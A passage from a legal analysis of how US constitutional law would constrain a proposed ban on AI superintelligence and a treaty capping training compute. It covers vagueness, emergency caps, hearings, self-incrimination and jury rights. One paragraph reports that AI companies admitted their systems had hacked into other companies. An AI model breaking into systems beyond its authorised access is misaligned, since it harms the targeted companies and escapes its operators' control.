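A court might uphold the provision by reading it narrowly. In Skilling v. United States (2010), the Supreme Court limited a vague ban on depriving people of "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks. Judges could likewise limit "automate" to research that runs without people, which would protect existing laboratories but defeat the sponsors' stated aim. Courts give press releases little weight when they interpret a criminal law, and they tend to resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favor.

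Schlangen's two complaints are also in tension. If the bill clearly covers today's leading models, their developers have fair notice, and their objection is that Congress has banned too much, which the due process clause does little to prevent. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, which concerned teaching terrorist groups, the Court held that people whose conduct a law plainly covers can't complain that it is unclear for others. *Johnson* weakened that rule somewhat, but a laboratory that had advertised its automated research would still have a weak vagueness claim.

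The sponsors want the bill to cover abilities AI already has. Casar said it would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an earlier announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had hacked into other companies, and noted that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover one breach. It also quoted the three companies' past promises to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind.

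Some employees at AI companies support the bill. Others want something milder. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

Congress could make the research trait more precise. The 2026 study that InfoCom describes, whose signers include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that companies report the share of their research that AI performs, the pace of progress, and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. A statute could cap that share, measured by a method the department published in advance. Companies would argue over the method, but they could do so before anyone faced a criminal charge.

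### A number that can change overnight

A limit on computation avoids most of these difficulties. An engineer can calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. At peak speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about four months to reach 10^25 FLOP. Vagueness challenges to numerical limits rarely succeed because such limits, like speed limits, are clear.

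The statute would still have to say whether training done by others counts toward a company's total. Suppose a company downloads a model that someone else trained with 9.9×10^24 FLOP and adds 2×10^23 of its own. The total is 1.01×10^25, but the company did only about 2 percent of the training and may not know the original figure. The recklessness standard would probably protect it if it had no reason to suspect the total, but a clear counting rule would be better.

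Under the draft treaty, the agency's director-general could lower the cap immediately for 30 days. Suppose the company with 1,000 chips starts a run of 9×10^23 FLOP, which is legal under the 10^24 cap and takes about ten days. On the seventh day, when the run has already used about 6×10^23 FLOP, the director-general cuts the cap to 5×10^23.

Congress could not punish the company for those first seven days, because Article I of the Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which make conduct a crime after it has happened. Due process gives similar protection when an agency changes its standards. In FCC v. Fox (2012), the Court unanimously set aside penalties for brief profanity and nudity on television because the Federal Communications Commission adopted its stricter policy only after the broadcasts.

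Congress could forbid the company to continue training, and perhaps to keep the partly trained model. In Samuels v. McCurdy (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia seize liquor that a man had bought legally for his own use before the state banned possession. The law punished only keeping the liquor after the ban.

The harder question is when the company must know about the change. Congress has faced a similar problem with new drugs, which chemists can alter faster than Congress can ban them. It let the attorney general ban a drug temporarily, and the Court unanimously upheld that power in Touby v. United States (1991). But the attorney general must publish notice 30 days before the ban begins. If Congress copied that rule, a director-general's emergency limit would expire at about the time it took effect in the United States.

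A statute could solve this by requiring the department to notify each operator individually. The department could use the register of covered chip clusters to send every listed operator an order within hours. Prosecutors could then charge only people who kept training after receiving the order. Operators of undeclared clusters would get no order, but they would already be breaking the registration rule. Under United States v. Hark (1944), a wartime case on meat prices, the government could still prosecute a violation after the temporary limit had expired.

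### Refused and paused training runs

The due process clause also requires fair procedures when the government takes away someone's liberty or property, but it does not give everyone a hearing on every rule. In Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization (1915), the Court held that Denver property owners had no right to be heard individually before Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city. A training cap or a national pause is a general rule of the same kind, so a company's remedy would be to persuade Congress.

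A company also could not demand a hearing to prove that its model is harmless if the law depends only on the amount of computation used. In Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe (2003), a man on the state's public register of sex offenders wanted a hearing on whether he was still dangerous. The Court ruled unanimously that he had no right to one, because his listing depended only on his conviction. If a ban instead depended on a model's dangerous traits, companies could contest more facts and would get more hearings.

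A company that is refused a new run must first show that it had a legitimate claim to approval. It would have one if the statute required officials to approve every application that met listed conditions, but probably not if they could refuse at their discretion. The draft treaty points toward such a claim because it names a ground for refusal and treats silence after 30 days as approval.

An order to pause a run that the government has already approved takes away a permission the company holds, so courts apply the due process test from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the value of a better one, and the government's interest, including cost.

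The government could often act first and hold the hearing later. In Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), the Court unanimously upheld a law that made inspectors stop a mine at once if it threatened the public. The owner could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to rule on the request within five days. In FDIC v. Mallen (1988), the Court upheld the suspension of an indicted bank president, even though he might have had to wait 90 days for a decision.

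A 90-day pause would cost the company with 1,000 chips about $1.5 million in depreciation alone, at the rate used for its takings claim. That is a substantial private interest, and a judge might insist on something closer to the mining law's five days. According to Tom's Guide, the department could also order a system disconnected, modified or made inoperative. A company can recover from a pause, so the case for a hearing in advance is much stronger when officials want to destroy a model that is not running.

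Secret evidence would also cause legal problems. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farm sites near a Navy installation in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2014 that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. A laboratory whose work officials paused because of a foreign government's report could expect the same right.

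Dissolving a company needs the strongest safeguards. Banking law already gives Congress a model. After a national bank is convicted of money laundering, regulators must hold a hearing on whether to end its charter. Federal courts can also dissolve a business under the racketeering statute, but they must provide for the rights of innocent people. At an AI company, these might be shareholders and staff who knew nothing about an illegal training run.

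The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines would limit forfeiture. In United States v. Bajakajian (1998), the Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a man whose crime was failing to report that he was taking the cash abroad.

A company could argue more broadly that the freedom to do business is itself a liberty that Congress may not restrict without a very good reason. The Court accepted this kind of argument in Lochner v. New York (1905), when it struck down a limit on bakers' working hours for interfering with their freedom of contract. It abandoned that approach in 1937, when it upheld a minimum wage for women in Washington State.

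By then most justices had concluded that the Constitution does not mention freedom of contract and that the earlier cases had let judges impose their own economic views. Voters who dislike an economic law can elect people to change it. In Ferguson v. Skrupa (1963), the Court upheld a Kansas law that let only lawyers run debt-adjustment businesses. It refused to act as a "superlegislature" that weighed whether the law was wise.

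Stricter review still protects a few rights that the Constitution doesn't mention, but the Court usually asks whether such a right is deeply rooted in American history, and training large models is not. Rational-basis review would therefore apply to the business claim, and the hacking incidents would give Congress a sufficient reason for a pause. Casar acknowledged that some critics oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement. They may be right that it would fail, but a law can pass rational-basis review without being effective.

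Some lower courts reject laws that serve only to protect established firms. In 2013 the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for Benedictine monks whom Louisiana had barred from selling wooden caskets because they were not funeral directors. A new AI company could argue that a cap protects older companies, which would keep their existing models, but the government's safety reasons should be enough to overcome that argument.

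### Compelled declarations

The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination matters for a treaty that depends on honest declarations, because some of the people making them will have broken the law.

In Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board (1965), the Court set aside, without dissent, government orders requiring two men to register as members of the Communist Party. Other laws made it a crime to belong to the party knowing that it aimed to overthrow the government by force. The Court contrasted the orders with income tax returns, which contain neutral questions for the whole public, whereas registration was aimed at a group already suspected of crime.

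The Court extended this protection in two cases on January 29, 1968, each by seven votes to one. James Marchetti, a Connecticut gambler, had not registered for a federal tax on people who take bets. Gambling was illegal in almost every state, and tax officials gave the register to prosecutors. Miles Haynes had an unregistered sawed-off shotgun, and the firearms law required registration mainly from people who had acquired such weapons illegally. In both cases the Court held that properly claiming the privilege is a complete defense to a charge of failing to register.

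The treaty's ordinary declarations would probably survive a Fifth Amendment challenge, because owning chips and training small models would be legal. The required-records rule would also support them. In Shapiro v. United States (1948), the Court let the government use a produce dealer's sales records against him because wartime price controls required him to keep them. Grosso v. United States (1968), a companion to Marchetti's case, set three conditions for the rule. The recordkeeping requirement must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind the business normally keeps, and the records must have some public aspect. Chip inventories and computing job logs would probably meet all three.

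A form that required people to list every training run above the cap since the ban began would violate the Fifth Amendment, at least when applied to individuals, because only offenders would have anything to list.

The Supreme Court has held since 1906 that a corporation can't use the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination to withhold documents. In Braswell v. United States (1988), it applied the rule to Randy Braswell, who ran his business through two small corporations whose other directors were his wife and mother. Braswell argued that by producing the papers he would be testifying that they existed and that he had them. The Court ruled against him, five to four, because he held them for the corporations. It added that prosecutors could not tell a jury that he personally had produced them.

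### An engineer and her employer

Suppose a company in Texas completes a training run of 3×10^24 FLOP two months after the 10^24 cap takes effect. An engineer started the job on her manager's orders, although a colleague had warned her that it would exceed the limit. Congress then requires every company and person who took part in such a run to declare it within 60 days, and makes it a crime not to.

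The company must file the declaration even if every employee who knows about the run would incriminate himself by answering. In that case, it has to appoint someone else to gather the facts, such as an outside lawyer, as the Court explained in United States v. Kordel (1970). Prosecutors can use the declaration against the company. They can also use the company's computing logs against the engineer, since nobody forced her to create them as testimony.

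The engineer can refuse to file her own declaration under *Marchetti*. She should claim the privilege in writing to the department. In *Garner v. United States* (1976), a man had reported his gambling income on his tax returns, and the Court let prosecutors use the returns because he could have claimed the privilege instead of answering.

If the engineer also keeps the company's records, she must hand over the logs, but she doesn't have to explain them. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Court held that a union official could refuse to tell a grand jury where the union's missing books were. The engineer could similarly refuse to answer incriminating questions in the researcher interviews that the revised Article IX allows.

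The government could still compel her to testify by granting her immunity. Under Kastigar v. United States (1972), it would then have to prove that any evidence it used against her came from a source independent of her testimony, which would be hard if her answers had led investigators to the logs. Prosecutors would probably save immunity for junior staff and use their testimony against executives.

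Her employer might ask her the same questions and threaten to fire her if she refused to answer. A private company can normally do this because the Fifth Amendment restrains only the government, but the amendment also applies when the company is acting for the government. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Court threw out the convictions of police officers who had been told to answer questions about fixing traffic tickets or lose their jobs. In 2019 a federal judge in New York applied *Garrity* to a Deutsche Bank trader because investigators had in effect handed their inquiry to the bank. A statute that ordered AI companies to question their staff would raise this problem in every case.

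Under a treaty, if the agency shared the engineer's declaration with other member countries, one of them might also prosecute her when she traveled. In United States v. Balsys (1998), the Court held that the privilege generally does not cover fear of foreign prosecution. Aloyzas Balsys, a resident alien from Lithuania, had refused to answer questions about his wartime activities.

Justice David Souter's majority opinion left open the possibility that the privilege might apply if the United States and its allies had enacted similar criminal codes against offenses of international character, and American officials granted immunity to collect evidence for the other countries. An AI treaty that required every member to punish the same conduct would come close to that situation.

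Congress fixed the firearms law in 1968, and an AI statute could do the same. The new law required registration only from people who lawfully made or transferred weapons, and it barred prosecutors from using the information to prosecute registrants for earlier or simultaneous offenses. The Court upheld it in United States v. Freed (1971). A similar protection would let the engineer file safely and produce more honest declarations, which may matter more to the treaty than convicting her. Congress could exclude the company from this protection.

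### Indictment and jury

If the government charged the engineer, it would have to give her the protections that the military courts in *Reid* denied. A crime punishable by more than a year in prison requires a grand jury indictment, unless the defendant waives it. A crime punishable by more than six months requires a jury trial, and the jury must be unanimous, a rule that *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) extended to state courts.

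The jury would have to find every element of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt, including the size of the run. In United States v. Gaudin (1995), the Court held that a judge could not decide whether a false statement was material, an element of the charge that courts had long treated as a legal question. The treaty agency's finding that a run exceeded the cap would therefore be evidence at most. Under a ban on precursor traits, twelve jurors would have to agree that a model could automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

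Using the finding as evidence would also raise a Sixth Amendment problem, because defendants have the right to confront the witnesses against them. In Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts (2009), prosecutors offered sworn certificates that a substance was cocaine, and the Court required the analysts to testify in person. International inspectors often have legal immunity from testifying, so Congress would want the treaty to require their agency to waive that immunity, or would want American agents to take the same measurements.

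Companies have jury rights as well. In Southern Union Co. v. United States (2012), a judge had calculated a gas company's fine for illegally storing mercury by the number of days. The Court held that the jury must find the facts that raise a large criminal fine. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), it held, six to three, that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud in its own hearings without a jury. The Court still allows agencies to decide some disputes that Congress creates by statute, so an AI department might be able to fine companies for late reports itself, though suing in federal court would be safer.

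A jury could also acquit the engineer after the treaty agency concluded that the run was illegal. The Fifth Amendment would then bar the federal government from trying her again for the same offense, even if other countries disagreed with the verdict.
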